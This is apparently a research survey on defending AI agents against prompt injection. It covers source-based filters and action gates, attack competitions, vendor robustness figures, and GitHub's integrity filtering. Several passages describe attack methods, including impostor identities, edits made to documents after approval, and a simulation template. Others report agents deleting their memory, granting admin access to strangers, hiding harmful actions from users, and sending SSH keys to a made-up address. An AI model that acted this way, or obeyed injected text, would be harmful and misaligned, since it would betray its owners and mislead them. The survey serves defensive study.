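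Finding those sources takes a good router. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced it, the router loosened 67 default rules instead of 2, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. A company can forbid the router from loosening any default, which reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four routers tested. Utility then fell to between 15% and 18% with the three cheaper routers but stayed at 36.7% with Opus, so the stricter setting looks worthwhile for an agent that moves money if Opus is the router.

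Three of the five people who developed ROPE also helped create AgentDyn, and the comparison depends on how well they set up the competing defences. They corrected the scoring of three attacker goals that had counted blocked attempts as successful attacks, but they applied the correction to every defence. The choice of agent models also limits the findings, because the best models of 2026 follow far fewer injections than the models tested, even without an added defence, so ROPE would have less to remove.

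### Attacks adapted to ROPE

AutoDojo, an attack program developed by four of ROPE's five authors, used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each injection over six rounds against the running defence. On AgentDyn, the rewritten attacks succeeded against ROPE in at most 0.2% of cases on each of three models. The attack success rate against DRIFT with Qwen3-235B rose from 7.1% to 28.5%, probably because DRIFT's judge reads the attacker's text.

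AutoDojo was not a strong attacker, though. Against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, its rewritten injections succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the stock wording, so its results are weak evidence of how well a defence would hold. For ROPE, the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment, because no rewording can put a stranger's account number into a trusted text. A better attacker could still look for harm that the guarded parameters don't cover.

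ROPE also stopped attacks that were spread over time. The long-running attacks in AgentLAB plant pieces of an attacker's goal in emails, calendar entries and files so that no single text looks hostile. They succeeded 71.0% of the time against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent and never against ROPE, across roughly 250 cases on each of three models. They failed against ROPE because the thief's account number could only come from untrusted sources.

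### Bills that ROPE refuses to pay

In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it by following the instructions on the bill. The agent downloads the bill and proposes a transfer to the account printed on it. ROPE blocks the transfer because the account number appears nowhere else. The bill is genuine and there is no attack, but ROPE would have to treat a thief's account number on the same page the same way.

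ROPE's main drawback is that it can block calls needed for legitimate tasks. Across AgentDyn and three parts of the older AgentDojo benchmark, agents using ROPE failed 215 of 411 tasks with no attacker present. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of those failures, and in 83 of the 96 the agent needed a value that appeared only in text outsiders could write. Another 10 came from harmless rewording, such as a slightly different title for a calendar event. Most of the other 119 failures would have happened without ROPE, because the agent wasn't capable of completing the task.

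A company with regular suppliers can solve this by endorsing each supplier's account once. After a clerk has saved the confirmed account in a protected record, the router can let later payments use the account number from that record. A consumer who asks an agent to pay an unfamiliar bill has no such record and would have to approve the payee personally.

Under the stock attack, 51 of about 3,400 attempts got past ROPE, or 1.5%. None was on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attack success was zero on all three models tested, including under AutoDojo's attacks. The successes had other causes:

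- In 23 cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer to the user. ROPE checks tool calls and not answers.
- In 21 cases, the harm was in free text sent to an approved destination. In one of them, the user asked for a summary of an article to go to a colleague, and the agent also sent her a phishing link that an attacker had planted in the article.
- In 7 cases, the request had left a sensitive value entirely to untrusted content, and the router had let any value through.

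Hiding untrusted text from the model can also cause harm. In another task, the user asked the agent to send the SSH keys linked to a GitHub account to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. PFI had replaced every correspondent's address with a placeholder, so the agent made up a plausible address and sent the keys there. With ROPE, the agent could read the real address and completed the task. A filter that withholds information a task requires should therefore make the agent stop and ask, because the agent may otherwise guess.

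### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, a 2025 system whose developers include some of AgentDojo's, settles the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the cleaning invoice, it would work as follows:

1. A model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program, for example to open the invoice, find the amount, look up the supplier's account and order the transfer.
2. Special software, the interpreter, runs the program. When it needs a value from the invoice, it gives the text to a second model that has no tools and returns only that value.
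3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it, and carries the tags over to anything computed from the value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a written policy. If the payee's account came from the invoice, the policy can block the transfer or ask the employee to approve it.

An injection in the invoice can't add a step, because the program already exists. It can at most corrupt a value, and that value's tag shows its source.

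Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, but the extra tokens would cost little for a company paying a few hundred invoices a month. Its developers demonstrated two ways it can leak data. In one, the attacker's text causes an error that stops the program, and whether the program stops can depend on a secret. They also discuss a third leak, through timing, which their version mitigates. These leaks matter more for confidential data than for transfers.

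CaMeL completed none of the 60 AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models. This is probably because it follows a fixed program, which suits a routine payment but can't easily adapt when the next step depends on the contents of an email. Since the same design has utility scores of both 77% and zero, a single figure for how much restricting sources reduces utility would mean little without specifying the kind of task.

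FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes:

1. The system labels each tool result for integrity, meaning whether its source is trusted, and for confidentiality, meaning who may read it.
2. It stores untrusted results in variables, so the model that plans the work sees only a variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a restricted question about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting.
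4. If the planning model does read untrusted text, its own label drops accordingly. Before a consequential action, ordinary software checks the labels on the model's input and on the values in the call.

A stranger's invoice can sit in a variable while the agent pays the electricity bill, without contaminating that payment. This reduces the false alarms caused by counting everything in a session as an influence. Narisetty and colleagues give no overall figure for how many tasks agents fail to complete because of FIDES. They class both CaMeL and FIDES as hard to add to an existing agent, because CaMeL needs the agent rewritten and FIDES needs its own planner. Ma and colleagues did not include FIDES in their comparison.

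### Progent, which checks actions and not sources

Researchers often group Progent with these systems, but it doesn't track sources at all. It is an action gate with rules that a language model writes:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values.
2. Ordinary software compares every proposed call with the rules and blocks any that break them.
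3. When a tool returns something new, the model may revise the rules so that the agent can continue.

A Progent rule can limit transfers to a particular account. It can't require that the account number came from the supplier's record, because Progent checks the number without tracking its source. Untrusted text can also influence the rules in step 3, because the model that revises them reads what the tools return.

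Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that attacks aimed at the rule-writing model still rarely worked. Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, ran a similar test in June 2026 with a much weaker agent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They tested eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack tried to get the rule-writing model to allow the attacker's goal by presenting it as a routine step that had already been approved.

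| | No defence | Progent, stock attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: attack success | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack: attack success | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace: attack success | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but it stopped the agent from finishing about two-fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed under attack. The loss was entirely in Slack and the office workspace. In banking, utility under the stock attack stayed at 31.9%, which fits the pattern that tight rules interfere less with payments than with open-ended office work. Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

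The adaptive result is harder to interpret. The average attack success rate fell from 4.2% with the stock attack to 2.6% with the adaptive one, but an adaptive attack that does worse than the stock version is probably a bad attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite wording, meant for the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, successful attacks doubled from 4 to 8 in 216 runs. They dismiss that change as tiny, and it may well be chance, but the result doesn't show that payments are safe.

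A defence can also look effective because the agent is too weak to carry out the attack. In the office tasks, Qwen2.5-7B read the injections, ignored them and answered the user's question, so a third of the experiment couldn't distinguish Progent from no defence. A stronger agent might follow the same injections. Repeating the tasks three times measures random variation between runs, but it doesn't add new tasks, models or a second style of attack. The experiment also didn't test an attacker who needs only actions that the rules already permit.

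On AgentDyn, Progent's attack success rate was between 1.7% and 17.1%, depending on the model, and utility never exceeded 10%. These results are much worse than those its developers reported for AgentDojo. Rules written from the user's request alone are often too strict when details arrive later, and revising them based on tool output can make them too permissive.

### Putting the source label inside the model

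All the systems above leave the model unchanged and restrict what surrounds it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the model to receive a source label with every token. Software assigns each token to one of four rings: 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted content.

The label enters the model in two places. The model first adds a learned vector for the ring to the vector for the token itself. The ring then affects attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. For a current token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the attention score becomes

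*a_ij* = (*q_i* · *k_j*) / √*d* + *B*(*r_i*, *r_j*)

where the fraction is the ordinary score, based on content, and *B* is a number that depends only on the two tokens' rings. At the start of the final training stage, *B* is zero for most pairs but −*δ*, a large negative number, when a token from ring 1 or 2 looks at one from ring 3. Because attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, this multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^(−*δ*) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A *δ* of 10, for instance, would cut it to about 1/22,000 of its former size. The wording of an injection can't change its ring.

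Zhang and colleagues trained four small models this way, the largest with 8 billion parameters. As a control, they trained the same models on the same examples without the ring machinery. The attacks were injections in text tasks such as classifying messages and solving maths problems, with no tools. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | Training with source labels |
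|---|---|---|---|
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel's test set | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Maths tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Optimised trigger (NeuExe) | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

The last two rows show adaptive attacks by someone with full access to the model's weights. The paper's text gives 0.9% instead of 1.6% for the final figure, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Ordinary training accounts for much of the improvement, but the labels clearly add something. With Mistral-7B, attack success on PI-Attack was 17.8% after ordinary training and 0.03% with labels. The finished Llama model's protection depended almost entirely on *B*. When Zhang and colleagues set that term to zero, attacks succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time across four test sets, far more often than against the original model.

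These results are much less useful for an invoice, however, because of how they labelled the text. In the training examples, the surrounding document is in ring 2, and only the injected passage is in ring 3. The labels therefore mark exactly which words are hostile, which is information a real system doesn't have. Software that can identify only the sender would have to put a stranger's entire invoice in ring 3, and the model would then largely ignore the amount and the due date along with the injection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate text in ring 3 is suppressed too.

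The utility test did not measure this drawback, because none of its 805 general requests required information from an untrusted document. It compared each labelled model's answers with those of the original model, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama won 48.8% of the comparisons and Mistral won 42.7%. For a payment agent, the design amounts to a source filter inside the model, and someone still has to decide which sources to exclude. It could still be useful if the software put line items from known suppliers in ring 2 and everything else in ring 3.

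### When the platform doesn't know the source

Ma and colleagues say that real platforms already hold much of the information needed to apply source rules, such as verified senders and account ownership records, but that coverage is uneven. The software around the agent must also carry this information through to the tool call. For example, an email service may verify a sender, but the connector that hands the message to the agent may pass on only the display name.

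ROPE treats text without a stamp as untrusted, so a missing stamp reduces the agent's utility. A false stamp can cost money. The benchmarks supply complete and correct stamps, so their results don't measure how often stamps would be missing or false in a real company.

### Source restriction and text inspection under one attacker

None of the experiments described so far sets a plain source filter against a rewriting sanitiser, on the same tasks and under the same adaptive attacker. The nearest thing is a less prominent part of ROPE's evaluation. Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against detectors and source-based systems on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

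| Defence | What it restricts | Utility | Stock attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Text that looks hostile | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Protect AI | Text that looks hostile | 47.4% | 7.6% | 16.0% |
| PFI | What the planning model sees, by source | 41.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| ROPE | Sensitive values, by source | 58.9% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

PFI is the closest of these to a source filter. Both PFI and PIGuard stopped every standard attack and reduced utility by similar amounts. Once the attacker adapted, PIGuard let through about a quarter of the attacks and PFI about one in eighty. The theory predicts this difference, since the attacker can change a text's wording but not its source.

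This table is not a reliable guide to the size of the gap, because both detectors are small classifiers and the comparison includes neither PromptArmor nor any other method that deletes the injection and lets the agent continue. Adaptive attacks on PFI succeeded 8.8% of the time with Qwen3-235B, so hiding text by source didn't work equally well on every model. MELON, which examines the agent's behaviour rather than sources, apparently limited attack success to 2.3% with GPT-4o-mini, though the agent then finished only 29.5% of its tasks under attack. The much stronger search in *The Attacker Moves Second* had already beaten MELON most of the time on newer models, but nobody has tested ROPE or PFI against that search.

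*Origin Is All You Need* compares its labelled model with PromptLocate, a method that finds injected passages so that software can remove them. On four sets of fixed attacks, PromptLocate missed between 0% and 8% of injections, and the labelled model followed fewer than 1%. But Zhang and colleagues scored PromptLocate only on whether it noticed the injection, and they ran their adaptive attacks only on their own models. Their model also had the advantage of labels that marked the injected words.

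Comparing separate studies can support a claim about which defences work better. For example, rewording raised attack success sharply against most text-based defences and hardly at all against ROPE, and ROPE's proof explains why. The comparison can't show how many times better a defence works, because the studies use different models, tasks and attackers, and a detector's result depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried.

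A larger experiment of the same kind would still have another problem, because these benchmarks put the injection in untrusted text by design. A filter that excluded all untrusted text would automatically bring the attack success rate to 0%, however the injection was worded, so the test would measure only how many tasks the agent could still do. The filter's security depends on how often an attacker gets text in through an approved source, which the test wouldn't measure. A fair test would give the attacker a fixed budget to spend on either better wording or reaching an approved channel, and would run the filter and the sanitiser on the same invoices.

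## Attack competitions and red-team tests

In most of the experiments above, the researchers who tested a defence also supplied the attacks, so a low attack success rate could mean a strong defence or a weak attacker. Competitions reduce this problem by paying outsiders to break a system they didn't design. Hundreds of people try different ideas, drop the ones that fail and build on the ones that work. The human competitors in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat every scenario this way. In red-team tests, professional attackers or attack software try to break the system instead.

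An early public example was Freysa, a game from November 2024. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to try to persuade an agent to release its prize fund, which its instructions forbade. Several hundred messages failed before the winner convinced the agent that its tool for paying out money was for receiving it, and collected about $47,000. The game depended on messages from the public, so restricting who could write to the agent would have ended it, but a rule outside the model that blocked every transfer would have protected the money.

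### A simulated mailbox with five defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition much closer to the fake invoice. Microsoft researchers and others built a simulated email assistant, and each player wrote an email to it. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. The player succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. On the fourth level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. Players knew which defence they faced and learned which steps of an attack had worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

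In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to attack an AI assistant with prompt injections sent by email. The assistant ran on two 2024 models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. In the first round, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 attempts succeeded. The model made exactly the tool call the attacker wanted in about 24,400 attempts, but detectors had flagged 21,400 of those emails (88%).

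Evading a detector also seemed to make an attack weaker. About 2% of the undetected emails produced the tool call the attacker wanted, compared with 12% of the detected ones. Part of that difference may come from levels that had spotlighting but no detector.

Counting teams instead of attempts makes the assistant look much less safe. The table's middle column covers the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini. The last column averages all four levels and includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

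| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shield) | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | – |

TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads outside text. The judge, a language model prompted to flag injections, was clearly the best single defence. A thief who needs 500 emails for one success runs some risk of being noticed, but sending them costs almost nothing, and one team in six got past all the defences at once.

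For the second round, the organisers updated the detectors, removed special tokens from the emails, and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence for using several defences together, although the second round had only a quarter as many attempts as the first. The organisers also made these changes all at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

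The text classifier did worst because many of the attacks read like office email. In one successful email, a supposed colleague begged for help with a forgotten confirmation because the boss was angry. When Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on the emails that had triggered the tool, the original classifier caught 60% from the first round and 42% from the second, while the judge caught 99% and 97%.

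The collected emails also worked on models the players had never attacked, succeeding 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, although GPT-5 had scored at most 0.2% on existing agent benchmarks. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new emails from a list of the players' techniques, without feedback from the targets. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, a 2% success rate that is not especially low for an attacker who makes no effort to improve.

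### The Gray Swan challenges

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran a larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, with prizes totalling $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The agents had rules to follow in 44 scenarios, such as a shopping agent that must not buy a gun for a 14-year-old user. As Abdelnabi and colleagues note, the organisers added no external defences, so the models had only their training and instructions to protect them.

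Every model broke its rules repeatedly. Direct attacks, in which the player chatted with the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. These rates are per session, which is a larger unit than an attempt; only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. Direct and indirect attacks did not always have the same goals, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the models of early 2025 resisted attacks from users much better than attacks placed in documents.

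The organisers then picked 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most approached 100% with ten.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a follow-up competition that allowed only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each participant controlled one passage in an email, file or web page, and could see the conversation so far and the exact action they were trying to make the agent take. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not mention it in its answer to the user.

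The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count only attempts in which the agent both took the harmful action and hid it. They are too low for an agent that makes payments, because a stolen transfer is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus took it in about 2% of attempts, as inferred from the reported figures, which is four times its attack success rate.

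Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and players didn't run out of ideas, even against the strongest models. Still, they never succeeded against Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, whereas they succeeded against Gemini at least once in all 37.

Some attacks worked on more than one model. One player's template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks selected from successes against Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on the most robust one available.

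Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026, with unintended payments among the harms. It also announces a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in software that companies ship.

### Developers' own measurements

AI companies use similar attacks to test their models before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100.

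Sources differ on the setting of these tests. Narisetty and colleagues say the figures come from coding environments, where Gray Swan's attack software, Shade, adapted its attacks to the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark and doesn't mention coding. Anthropic's system card lists a Gray Swan tool-use benchmark and a coding test separately, so the figures may not come from coding tests, but the effect of repetition is informative either way.

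If the attempts were independent, the success rate within *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.953^*k*. The next table compares this with the reported figures. Its last column shows what the rate would be if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the test scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Reported | If attempts were independent | If only 63% of scenarios were vulnerable |
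|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The second assumption fits all three figures almost exactly. Three figures are too few to prove it, and a smoother mix of easy and hard scenarios would probably fit too. But the gap at 100 attempts, like the one in CAISI's repeated trials, suggests that some combinations of task and goal are much harder to attack than others.

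This makes an average a poor guide to any one company's risk. If the company's bill-paying agent resembles the vulnerable scenarios, a thief who sends 100 different invoices is almost certain to get one paid. If it resembles the others, sending more invoices may not help, and after a few dozen failures the thief would do better to try another company.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. On Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark, attackers beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. For other Anthropic models, Schneier gives rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, only slightly better than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These figures cover models available in July 2026, and both companies have released newer ones since.

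Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models did best, although another company built the test. Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models, so a later model may score better partly because its developer trained it on similar attacks. In that case, the score would be weaker evidence of how the model handles new attacks.

As with Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the setting. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. VentureBeat's figure for a web browser, where professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, is 31% before safeguards. None of these tests involved paying bills, so a company can't take the rate for a payment agent directly from them.

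In an earlier browser test, Anthropic's improved safeguards around the model made attacks much less likely to succeed, while the old ones had little effect. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks worked without these safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones.

Attackers are getting better too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares several models as automated attackers, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the target. Argon was also the best attacker, partly because it was good at rewording injections to look less suspicious. The paper links this skill to skill at other kinds of hacking. If that is right, older robustness scores will overstate how well a model resists attacks by newer models, even if the model being attacked hasn't changed.

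### Tests that let every message in

Like the benchmarks, nearly all these tests place the hostile text in the agent's input, so they measure how exposed the agent is without a source filter. In the first round of LLMail-Inject, the attacker's email reached the model's input in 98% of attempts. In the Gray Swan follow-up, the organisers inserted the player's text at a fixed place in the conversation.

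A rule that admitted only known senders would have blocked LLMail-Inject players unless they could fake or take over a known account. Some would have tried, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded. A filter that trusted whole sites would not have stopped Gray Swan's players, because they put their attacks in product reviews, advertisements and comments on code.

The success rates also don't transfer directly to real attacks. Dziemian and colleagues call theirs an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker rarely sees the conversation or knows which tools the agent has. But their competition lasted three weeks and had a total prize pool of $40,000. A thief who targets an agent with access to a company's bank account may stand to gain more than that, and can spend longer on the attack.

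### Live agents and people who were not their owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it, and it had to work out for itself whom to obey. Each ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and almost no limits on the commands it could run. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

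Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. They wanted to find out which failures were possible, so the study gives no success rates. The setup was also early and often faulty.

The agents did most of what strangers asked if it didn't look harmful. Both Opus agents ran commands and handled files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. After another researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash, one of the Kimi agents, gave him a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that were unrelated to him. A second Kimi agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's mail. When the researcher asked for the text of the emails instead, the agent returned the full text, including the Social Security number and a bank account number.

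In the most serious failure, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash checked the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher take over administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this method. The same method later got Ash to send a defamatory message about an invented person to its whole mailing list.

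Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still do the checking, and an attacker could try to persuade it to skip the check. Discord already authenticates the account behind each message, so ordinary software could compare the ID with the owner's and withhold everyone else's commands from the model. This source filter would work the same way in every channel, regardless of what was in the agent's memory, but it would fail if someone took over the owner's account.

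A researcher emailed the two Opus agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account, which could not settle the question because an impostor would have given the same reply as the owner.

The agent rejected all of a researcher's cruder attacks, which used encoded instructions, instructions in a picture, and more than 14 versions of fake administrator tags. As in LLMail-Inject, requests that looked like ordinary conversation were more dangerous than text that looked like an attack.

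One attack would also have got past a filter that checks a source only once. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the chat server in an online document and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and after they added new rules, Ash removed people from the server and tried to make other agents shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to. If the owner had approved the document before these edits, the approval would have covered them too, unless it applied only to the exact text the owner had read.

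## Source filters and injection attempts in deployed systems

To attack a deployed agent, an attacker has to get hostile text into its input, a step that organisers of attack competitions usually handle for the contestants. A few deployed systems now filter text by source before it reaches the agent. GitHub, where strangers' bug reports can contain injections, describes its filter in the most detail.

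### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets software projects run agents that do tasks such as sorting bug reports or repairing code. When an agent requests bug reports, proposed changes or comments, a gateway outside the model intercepts the results. According to GitHub, the gateway assigns each item an integrity level and removes any item below the workflow's minimum, so the model never reads it. The gateway also logs each removal with the author's name and the reason.

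| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by the project's owners, members and collaborators, by recognised bots and by users the project has named as trusted; everything in a private project |
| Unapproved | Text by past and first-time contributors |
| None | Text by anyone else |
| Blocked | Text by users the project has blocked |

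The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level. GitHub takes that relationship from its own account records, so a stranger can't raise the level by claiming in a comment to be a maintainer.

A maintainer can then endorse a single item. Adding a label the project has chosen for this purpose raises a bug report to "approved". If the project enables reactions, a thumbs-up or a heart does the same. By default, reactions count only if they come from accounts at "approved" or above. A thumbs-down from such an account lowers the item to "none", even if someone else has endorsed it. Nothing can raise the level of a blocked user's text.

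Endorsing an item therefore takes one click, which is convenient but lax. GitHub attaches the approval to the item and describes no check for later edits. If there is none, a stranger could submit an honest bug report, wait for the label and then rewrite the report, much as a researcher rewrote the document that the agent Ash had saved. Maloyan and Namiot's design avoids this by tying each approval to a hash of the exact content. Merging has a similar weakness, because a maintainer who has read every line of a proposed change may have only skimmed its description.

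In public projects the minimum is "approved" unless the project chooses another level, so by default an agent reads nothing from strangers. Private projects have no default filter, and the gateway would rate everything in them as approved anyway. That rating makes sense for colleagues' own words, but not for a customer's email that a colleague has pasted into a bug report.

Some agents have to read strangers' text to be useful. GitHub's guide for maintainers, *Example*, recommends a minimum of "approved" or "merged" for agents that change code, "unapproved" for agents that sort incoming reports, and "none" for agents that look for spam. A project can also name individual users, such as a contractor, whose text always counts as approved.

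The guide says the sorting agent sees all incoming content, but at the "unapproved" level the gateway still removes text from people with no previous connection to the project, who probably write many of the bug reports. A maintainer who wants the agent to read those reports has to endorse them one by one or lower the minimum level to "none".

An action gate that GitHub calls safe outputs makes a low minimum tolerable. The workflow lists in advance every kind of change the agent may make, and software blocks the rest. A sorting agent that may only add labels and post comments can't merge an attacker's code, whatever it has read, though it could still post something it shouldn't.

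GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why to filter by author. Attackers can evade a content filter by rephrasing their text, splitting it across several fields or surrounding it with harmless material, and maintainers who tighten the filter in response eventually get too many false alarms. Adaptive attacks exposed the same weaknesses in the laboratory. GitHub Next also names two limits of its method. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the gateway will rate the attacker's comments as approved. The gateway also records which text came from private projects but doesn't yet stop an agent from repeating it in public.

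GitHub gives no figures for how many projects use the filter, how much text it removes, or how many injections have got past it. Each project could count its own removals from the logs, but the logs would not show how many of the removed items were hostile. Even complete logs would therefore measure the text lost to the filter better than the protection it provides.

### DX Terminal Pro

The largest published trial with real money restricted the agents' inputs even more tightly, though for different reasons. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading event on the blockchain Base. In it, 3,505 agents, each with its own owner and vault of ether (ETH), made about 300,000 transactions worth some 20 million dollars in total. Owners could deposit money, change their settings,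 pause the agent or close the vault, but only the agent could choose what to buy and sell.

About every five minutes, software assembled a fresh prompt for each agent from a few sources:

- five settings that the owner had chosen on a scale of 1 to 5, such as trade size and appetite for risk
- the owner's written strategies
- prices, trading volumes and similar data for 12 tokens, taken from the blockchain
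- the agent's holdings and its recent decisions
- the time, and the rules of the event

The owner's settings and strategies were recorded on the blockchain, which ties them to the owner's account. The agents read no email, web pages, news or social media. Judging by the published prompt template, only the owner and the organisers could write sentences that an agent would read.

The model then had to choose exactly one of three actions: buy, sell or do nothing. Software outside the model rejected any trade that involved a token not on the list, exceeded the owner's maximum size, or was priced too far from the market. The agents' trading account could swap tokens but could not withdraw funds, change an owner's settings or call other programs. A hijacked agent therefore could not have sent its owner's money to a thief, but it could still have bought a worthless token from one.

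Barton and colleagues report no theft by injection, but this is weak evidence that the design prevents it. They measured whether the agents followed their owners' settings and whether valid trades went through (99.9% of valid trades did). Neither the study nor its appendix, which reproduces parts of the prompt, includes an injection test. Nobody knows how many hostile messages the agents read, and they may well have read none.

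The trial is more informative about the influences that remain when strangers can't write to an agent, such as a token's name. In a companion test called MEMEbench, the same group rebuilt trading situations from the event and rotated 383 names among the tokens while keeping the market figures the same. Over 18,560 decisions, the models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited only market data. The pattern was similar for models from four companies. Whoever names a token therefore has some influence over buyers, and a filter for commands wouldn't block it.

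Trading itself also influenced the agents. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults (45%) bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase increased the volume and momentum that the next agents saw. Barton and colleagues don't isolate a cause, but they think the shared model and prompt probably amplified the effect. They also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes.

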